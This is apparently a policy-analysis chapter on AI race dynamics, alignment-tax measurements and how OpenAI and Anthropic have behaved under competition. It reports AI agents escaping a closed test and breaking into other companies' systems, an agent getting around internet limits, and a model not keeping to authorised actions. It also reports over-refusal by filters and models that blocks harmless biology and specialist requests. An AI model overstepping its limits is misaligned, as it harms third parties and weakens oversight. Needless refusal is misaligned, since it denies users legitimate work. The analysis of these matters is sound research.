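### A common limit on speed

In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how racing compares with a common rule. The estimates cover the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same pace, the one that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6%.

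These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing into capability research, and set the strength of competition to produce that split. The outputs are the effects of changing the rules.

Slowing down helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. Companies acting together would accept another month's delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing company demands much more:

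3 × 0.25 + 7.5 = 8.25 points

The 3 appears because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The 7.5 comes from the incentive to win the prize, since a company that delays alone gives its two rivals a better chance of winning.

Gan compared several ways of reducing the risk:

| Scenario | Computing used for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 75% |
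| One company slows down alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All must spend 25% of computing on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| A common pace, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common pace, with no deadline | 0.06% | 6% |

The company that slows down alone reduces risk by only 27% as much as the same limit would if it bound everyone. Requiring all three companies to raise the share of computing they devote to safety from 5% to 25% helps more, but they respond by racing harder. If they also coordinated their pace, the risk would be 4.1%.

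The most effective rule is also extreme, since it almost stops capability research at first. If the rule is allowed to delay the companies by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47%.

Gan also found that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. In practice, companies release findings late and keep some of them private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

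The direction of these results is more robust than their size:

- **A lower starting risk.** If racing carries a 25% risk, a common pace reduces it to 3.8%, so the benefit shrinks from 69 points to 21.
- **A longer period.** If racing companies need 36 months, coordinated ones take 84, and the risk under coordination is 4%.
- **Weaker or stronger competition.** If a head start matters half as much, racing takes 29 months and the risk is 49%. If it matters twice as much, racing takes under 15 months and the risk is 81%.
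- **Less productive safety research.** If safety knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only prolong the danger, and even coordinated companies would not slow down.

The model also stops fitting if the racing period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk from racing is below about 12%, because no strength of competition then makes companies put exactly half of their computing into research. Below 12%, they would put in more than half even without a prize, because they are impatient and neglect others' losses. The 12% limit matters because, as Gan notes, surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though he expects the risk during a full-speed race to be higher than these general estimates.

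The companies in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep to it. They can't respond when a rival speeds up, so the kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe can't arise. This is one reason voluntary pledges on speed fail in the model.

### What the White House accord would change

Gan applied his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from speeding up. Writing the same controls into law would make them binding but leave each company free to choose its speed.

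The audits could still reduce risk. If they led every company to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the risk would fall from 75.0% to 53.6%. If they made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel 26 to 34% of the gain. Gan did not model how well the audits would work.

Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that audits could also make mutual restraint easier if they showed companies how far their rivals' internal models had advanced. But as Gan points out, the accord does not require anyone to publish audit results, so it may not have this effect.

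### Whether rules protect incumbents

David Sacks alleged regulatory capture, arguing that large companies can bear the cost of rules more easily than small ones. Han adds that heavy regulation can leave a few large companies in control of a market.

Several of the models give this objection some support, and an established company could quote any of the following results in its own favour. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a weak rule on the adapting company can wipe out nearly all of its profit while raising the builder's. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large subsidy makes AI safe by making competition hopeless. In Gan's model of racing companies, the risk rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four.

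But these results leave out most of what makes a monopoly harmful. Gan's model has no prices or demand, and Jensen and colleagues' model doesn't let new companies enter, so neither can show that a safer market with fewer companies would be better for the public.

The objection is also weaker against some rules than others. A limit on the share of computing that goes into capability research doesn't impose a fixed cost that only a large company can afford, though proving compliance might. When Fudenberg and Koh's companies pace themselves, the one behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits. A rule that copied this would apply only to the most advanced models and narrow the leader's advantage. Laufer and colleagues' example suggests binding the company that builds the model as well as its customers, as a further safeguard. Competition authorities would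 also have to keep an agreement about pace from becoming one about prices. Gan thinks the two can be distinguished, but he doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

### If foreign rivals are not bound

A national rule may slow a country's own companies while foreign ones keep racing. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of his model, so his 69-month figure applies to a rule that binds every relevant competitor. Governments may face the same temptation as companies, since a country may regulate too little in order to outcompete others, as Jensen and colleagues point out.

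Gan's result for a company that slows down alone suggests that, in a country with one company and two foreign rivals, a strict national rule would achieve about a quarter of what a worldwide one would. The foreign companies would slow down somewhat, because a rival that has nearly stopped is less of a threat. But rivals don't always respond this way. With three companies, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less.

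A national rule may therefore achieve much less than its supporters hope, but the objection doesn't show that it would achieve nothing. How much it achieves depends partly on the size of the country's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can be careful and still win only if it is far ahead of its rivals.

Countries might also restrain each other without a world government. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Both governments would have to consider the hazard serious and see each other's progress soon enough to respond. An agreement to share information about advanced systems might then be more useful than a joint promise to slow down that neither side could check.

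### Which rules would answer the problem

If companies are racing for a prize, requiring them to spend more on safety doesn't remove their reason to hurry. A better rule would let a company build a more capable model only after it had shown that its safety work was adequate for that model. This would raise safety while limiting speed, and would stop limiting speed once safety work caught up. Regulators would need to be able to tell whether the work was adequate, and none of the theoretical models explains how they could.

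Such a rule should cover the companies that build general-purpose models and require more than they would do anyway. It should apply only where the danger is substantial, counting the danger to the public as well as to the companies. Otherwise it could hold back useful work for little gain in safety.

Where companies themselves fear a disaster, requiring them to disclose the capabilities of their internal models might be enough to slow them down. Disclosure burdens them less than a limit on development speed, and it gives each company some assurance that its rivals aren't racing in secret. If the companies think the danger is small, only a binding limit will slow them down.

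Without better evidence, taxes and subsidies for computing are the riskiest choice. They can raise or lower safety depending on whether the alignment tax, θ, is larger than α/β, and we can't tell from theory whether it is in real AI systems.

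## Measurements: what alignment has cost in trained models

Some large models have scored higher on benchmarks after alignment training, while one model lost almost half its score in maths and science. Much of the difference comes from how researchers did the training.

### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

OpenAI ran into the tax while it was making InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 in three steps:

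1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. GPT-3 practised answering requests, and training reinforced the answers that the second model scored highly.

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People liked the resulting model's answers better, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. The team then changed the third step so that the model also kept practising its original task, predicting the next word of ordinary text. These are the scores, out of 100, for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

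| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with the original task mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2), no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP), no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
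| Picking the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag), no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

"With examples" means that the model first saw a few solved questions. The repair removed most of the losses, but it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP without examples. A version that had gone through only the first step, imitation, scored 15.8 on that test, so imitation alone was enough to cause most of the loss.

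OpenAI mixed in ordinary text to recover lost performance, which doubled the training time of the third step. Even so, the final training runs for the first and third steps took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, together 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. His figure is higher because it also covers staff, contractors and software. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he added that most of this cost doesn't depend on the model's size, so the same effort would be only 0.5 to 2% of the cost of a model ten times as expensive. However, he expected companies to spend more on aligning more expensive models.

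### Why larger models paid less

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried a much simpler method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. Small models did worse on language and programming tests, presumably because the long text confused them, but larger models did about as well as before. The team also trained a model to behave as if it had read the conversations, so that it didn't have to process them every time.

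A few months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their small models performed worse after training, a decline they described as "severe" alignment taxes. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters performed better after training when the prompt included no examples, and about the same when it did. The exception was a trivia test. Models already specialised in programming got better at it.

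The researchers suspect that larger models lose less because they retain more of their earlier training when trained on something new. They warn that extrapolating from small models to large ones could be misleading. The same caution applies to extrapolating from their own models, which were smaller than GPT-3 and came before the reasoning models that companies now sell.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

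Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when such a model learns to refuse harmful requests. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, which they trained on 1,000 harmful requests from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before responding.

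They then measured its average accuracy on three maths and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, though the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original.

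In Jensen and colleagues' model, θ measures how much safety falls as performance rises. Reasoning training improved performance but, without extra safety work, also led to more harmful answers, which suggests that θ was positive. The experiment cannot show whether θ was larger than α/β, the threshold above which more expensive computing makes AI safer. That would also require measuring how quickly safety and performance improve with computing.

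Two other reasoning models gave similar results. DirectRefusal lowered their accuracy on a graduate-level science test by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered it by 1 point for one model and 8 for the other, and it didn't reduce the second model's harmful answers. All three models came from the same original model, so they are not fully independent tests.

The training was also crude, since the models only learned to imitate example answers. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the development tax was trivial even though the performance tax was large. Huang and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to align its R1 reasoning model.

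### Ways to avoid the loss

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that the loss comes largely from changing too much of the model. They used the same DirectRefusal data on three smaller reasoning models. Retraining all the parameters lowered accuracy, as in the earlier study, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made the models about as safe as full retraining did and kept accuracy close to its original level.

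LoRA leaves each table of parameters, W, unchanged and adds a small correction:

new W = W + c × B × A

Here c is a fixed number, and B and A are two narrow tables that training adjusts. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. At the smallest setting, called rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts only 10,000 numbers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough. Their explanation is that refusing harmful requests requires a simple change, while ordinary training makes many unnecessary changes that interfere with reasoning.

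In their simplified mathematical model, the damage is roughly proportional to

(rank used − rank needed) ÷ dimensions of the original ability

Reasoning appears to have many dimensions, so a correction slightly larger than necessary does little harm. The method did not work on an instruction-following model without reasoning training, which fits this account. Even among reasoning models, it sometimes caused a slight loss. For example, the largest model did slightly worse on programming tests, while the smallest improved.

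*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also reports advantages for LoRA over full retraining and treats the safety tax as a form of forgetting. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the tax to the training data. Safety examples usually come from people or another model, so they don't match how the model being trained reasons. Compared with ordinary training, rewriting the examples to match improved average accuracy by 30.2% on the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% on another.

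Huang and colleagues had seen a hint of this. The model that lost only 1 point after SafeChain had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, and SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model. However, that model's share of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%, so the milder training also improved safety less.

These methods reduce the tax but do not reliably eliminate it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded from earlier studies that a slight loss remains. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) still treated the loss as a problem and proposed a reinforcement-learning method to avoid it. The 31-point loss from DirectRefusal is therefore best attributed to a bad method, and a careful developer would probably see a much smaller loss.

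### The cost of misuse filters

Developers also run classifiers, automated filters that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as help with making biological weapons. A filter doesn't change the model's underlying ability, but it uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

The filters in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and Anthropic later said they required 23.7% more computing. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews such filters, Anthropic estimated the next version's overhead at about 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, that version refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

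Much of the saving came from using two stages. As *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains, a cheap filter screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Suppose the cheap filter adds 0.5% to the computing, the expensive one adds 20%, and 2.5% of exchanges reach the second stage. The total is then

0.5% + 0.025 × 20% = 1%

The developer supplied all of these figures and measured them in different settings, so they don't give an exact rate of improvement. But the overhead clearly fell, from well above 10% to well below it. Leike thought a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

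Filters that wrongly flag few questions on average can still wrongly flag many from specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind the first filters, reports that they wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general test but 26% of those from a harder, graduate-level one. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce wrongful refusals by spending more on computing.

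The fall in refusals also didn't continue with Anthropic's more capable Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It acknowledged setting the filters to be more cautious than in any earlier launch, knowing they would block many more harmless requests. Most blocked requests can go to a less capable Claude model instead. In those cases, the tax for a biologist is the difference in quality between the two models.

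Another Fable 5 restriction covered work on building frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026), but users could not see when it applied. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible.

Independent tests suggest that wrongful refusals vary widely even between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models the sequences of toxins and of harmless biological molecules:

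| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, while the difference in toxins refused was small enough to be due to chance. Many of Sonnet 5's extra refusals therefore seem to have hindered legitimate users while adding little safety on this test.

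Safety training can also interfere with safety work. In *GMP* (2026), a content moderation test, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 20B failed to respond in over 90% of instances. Moderation requires reading offensive material, which a model may mistake for a harmful request. But most of the failures were empty responses, so some may have been technical faults.

### When alignment pays for itself

InstructGPT's overall alignment tax was probably negative, because people rated its answers so highly. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and still did 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some worked examples.

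Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. He thinks they probably would have preferred it even if the unaligned models had used much more computing to produce each answer. Companies therefore don't need a rule to make them do this kind of alignment work.

But following a user's instructions is only part of alignment. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The training made the model more useful for harmful requests as well as ordinary ones. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 rambled, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. InstructGPT also wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to.

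Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness too, and their larger models still didn't lose performance on most tests. But they found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A scoring model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger scoring models were better at judging both.

Customers have even less reason to pay for safety work that they never see. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, delaying its release and protecting it from theft may leave its answers unchanged. OpenAI, for example, checks for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' versions of its GPT-6 Astra model use software tools. *Exstill* reports that the company says these checks take significant computing. Most of the benefit may go to people who are not customers, so this kind of work fits the externality argument much better than instruction-following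 does.

### What benchmarks miss

A benchmark score doesn't include the cost of testing, delay or security, and it may not describe the actual product. When independent testers ran into Fable 5's filters, The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* noted that the problem had no simple fix. Testing without the filters measures a model that the public can't use, and scores obtained with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters.

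Benchmarks can also exaggerate the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues report that classification and question answering accounted for about 18% of OpenAI customers' use of its models, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. InstructGPT's losses on reading tests would have mattered little to many of those customers.

The safety measurements are limited too. Huang and colleagues, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman, counted how often models gave harmful answers to openly harmful questions. They didn't test whether someone could trick the models into answering, or whether the models would pursue aims of their own during a long task. A small tax in these experiments is the tax for teaching a model to refuse, and the tax for more complete alignment could be larger.

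The alignment tax could rise or fall as models become more capable. Larger models have tended to lose less performance when trained to be helpful and harmless, and developers have found cheaper ways to filter misuse. But a more capable model can also do more damage, which is why Anthropic accepted so many wrongful refusals with Fable 5. Leike expects developers to need help from AI systems once people struggle to evaluate a model's work, and the tools for doing this well were still in development when he wrote. Askell, Bai and colleagues had already suggested that aligning extremely capable systems might be a different kind of problem, and we can't use measurements of today's models to determine how large the tax would be for that problem.

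## Observation: what developers have done under competition

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that make some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do, much as the argument for a common rule predicts. But in 2026 both companies also stopped or delayed work, even though this put them at some disadvantage and no law required it.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

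The April 2025 version added an exception. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own for the same ability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may lower them only if:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to show this.

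The exception lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards only after a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. If safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI's scored 8 while the rival's scored 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 as long as the overall risk barely changed. If the rival's also scored 8, OpenAI would have to keep its own at 8.

A second poorly protected model adds little to the risk of misuse, because a criminal can already use the rival's. A second poorly supervised model does add to the risk of accidents, because each model can go wrong. The exception is therefore easier to justify for safeguards against misuse than for safeguards against misalignment, though its wording covers both.

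Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism when OpenAI announced it. The exception alone shows only that OpenAI expected competitive pressure. A public announcement that OpenAI was using it would be much stronger evidence.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic went further and withdrew a promise when version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The original 2023 policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

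Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

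Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even the most powerful states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing the model. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and published risk reports. It says it can't, by itself, guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

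An appendix sets out how rivals' behaviour affects the developer's promises. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
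| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic doesn't promise a delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, the situation where race models predict the most pressure to cut safety. Anthropic kept the appendix through several revisions, including version 3.4 in July 2026.

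This is the clearest written support for the argument, since a company known for caution gave up a demanding promise and named competition as the reason. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a forecast. A company that found the promise inconvenient for other reasons would also have a motive to blame its rivals.

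Its claim that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe is also open to dispute. In Gan's model, a company that slowed down alone still reduced the risk of catastrophe.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Developers also appear to have spent less time on testing. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4.

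Competition is an obvious explanation for shorter reviews, but OpenAI gives another. It says it can now improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. If those tests are good, reviews can be shorter without being worse.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, a delay that automation doesn't explain. Google had called the release experimental, but people could already use the model.

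OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities its framework requires it to track. This narrowed its required testing, but OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, so the change is weak evidence about the effects of competition.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios.

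On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped the training run involved. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer instead. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

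OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic had incidents of its own, in which its models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

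These decisions delayed both companies in a close race, so competition doesn't rule out restraint. But all of them followed failures. A company that has just lost control of its agents may face lawsuits, worried customers and new laws, and it may have to stop to find out what went wrong. The pauses are better evidence that companies respond to visible danger than that they prepare for danger they haven't yet seen.

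### Anthropic's delay since October

Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is a better test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented this and other voluntary measures as first steps towards the laws he wants. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he said no incident prompted the delay.

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model's parameters against theft. It continued small-scale research in the meantime and said it would wait longer if the improvements weren't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Dozens of its technical staff had already moved to safety and related work.

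Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Google, a rival, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date or can check when training starts. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes the company did postpone something.

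Anthropic had claimed a similar loss before. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and to give researchers time to study each new model first.

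Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, four to six times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted alone. The difference fits the theory well, since a company should accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too. But the 14-day wait is a trial, and Anthropic may have chosen a short period for practical reasons.

### What they would have done without rivals

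We can't use case histories to measure how much safety work competition has displaced, because we don't know what the same company would have done without rivals. Without them, OpenAI might have paused for three months in August instead of two weeks, or it might have done the same, since even a monopolist loses revenue when it delays a product.

The public cases are also a skewed sample. A company has good reason to announce a pause but is unlikely to announce a test it decided not to run. Reports about rushed reviews have the opposite bias, because a tester who had plenty of time has little reason to talk to a journalist. We therefore can't learn much about which behaviour is more common by counting examples on each side.

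A better study would follow many releases and check whether developers shortened their tests when a rival was about to launch. It would also need to control for differences between the models and improvements in testing. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could collect some of this information.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

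### What developers ask for

Many people in these companies say they want help to slow down. Employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

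The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing. Without a way to check on its rivals, a company that slows down can't tell whether they have slowed down too.

Amodei asked for more in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and OpenAI's July incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, but he argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

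His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits outside evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting evaluators. This is consistent with its safety policy, because admitting evaluators disadvantages a company much less than slowing down alone does.

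Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, also endorsed the essay, but he thought research was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his suggestion that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of a released model, but not from an accident inside the company that built it.

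OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). By November, Amodei had outlined what he wanted such rules to require. In addition to the waiting period, he proposed:

- **risk assessments** when a developer starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release;
- **independent tests and audits**, with regulators able to block training or use that poses an unacceptable risk;
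- **outside evaluators** in every frontier company;
- **limits tied to capability**, so that regulators could stop a developer from training or releasing a more powerful model if its safety work was inadequate.

The last proposal comes closest to what the race models support. Amodei does not specify the capability thresholds, which he would leave to a qualified agency.

Developers disagree about whether an industry-wide slowdown is necessary. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that it wasn't. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies can delay products on their own without falling far behind competitors, they have less need of a common rule. But delaying one product doesn't show that a company would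 accept the much longer delays that a serious danger might require.

### Self-interest

Companies could ask for rules to protect their profits. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei published his second essay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had first presented the training delay to investors as a business risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". After the listing, the company presented the delay as leadership on safety.

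Some of Anthropic's proposals would also weaken its competitors. Amodei supports limits on chip exports to China. Willison reports that he also supports a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Both measures would help American developers of expensive models.

Other proposals are harder to explain this way. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the national one, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Both could cost Anthropic money. He would also exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the objection that only large ones can afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, still thinks rules aimed at the leading developers would let those companies write the rules and keep others out.

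A company may have two self-interested reasons to ask for a rule. It may want to be more careful but expect to fall behind its rivals if it does so alone, as we would expect if the argument for common rules is right. Or it may want a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, which isn't evidence about whether competition reduces safety. We can't tell from the requests alone which motive is stronger. What a company gives up before any rule exists is better evidence, as are the parts of a proposal that would hurt it.

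### Whether markets punish carelessness

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the idea that competition favors careless companies, arguing that unsafe products have often done badly in the market. They accept that companies have competed by cutting back on safety when other people suffered the harm, but they think ordinary regulation can correct this. They worry more about how companies use AI in particular industries than about a race to develop it.

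Robotaxis are a good example of such punishment. In 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding. Cruise's carelessness was very expensive, but a regulator imposed much of that cost.

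Strict regulation can also be good for business. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of airlines, which benefit commercially because governments are vigilant about safety and investigate every accident in detail.

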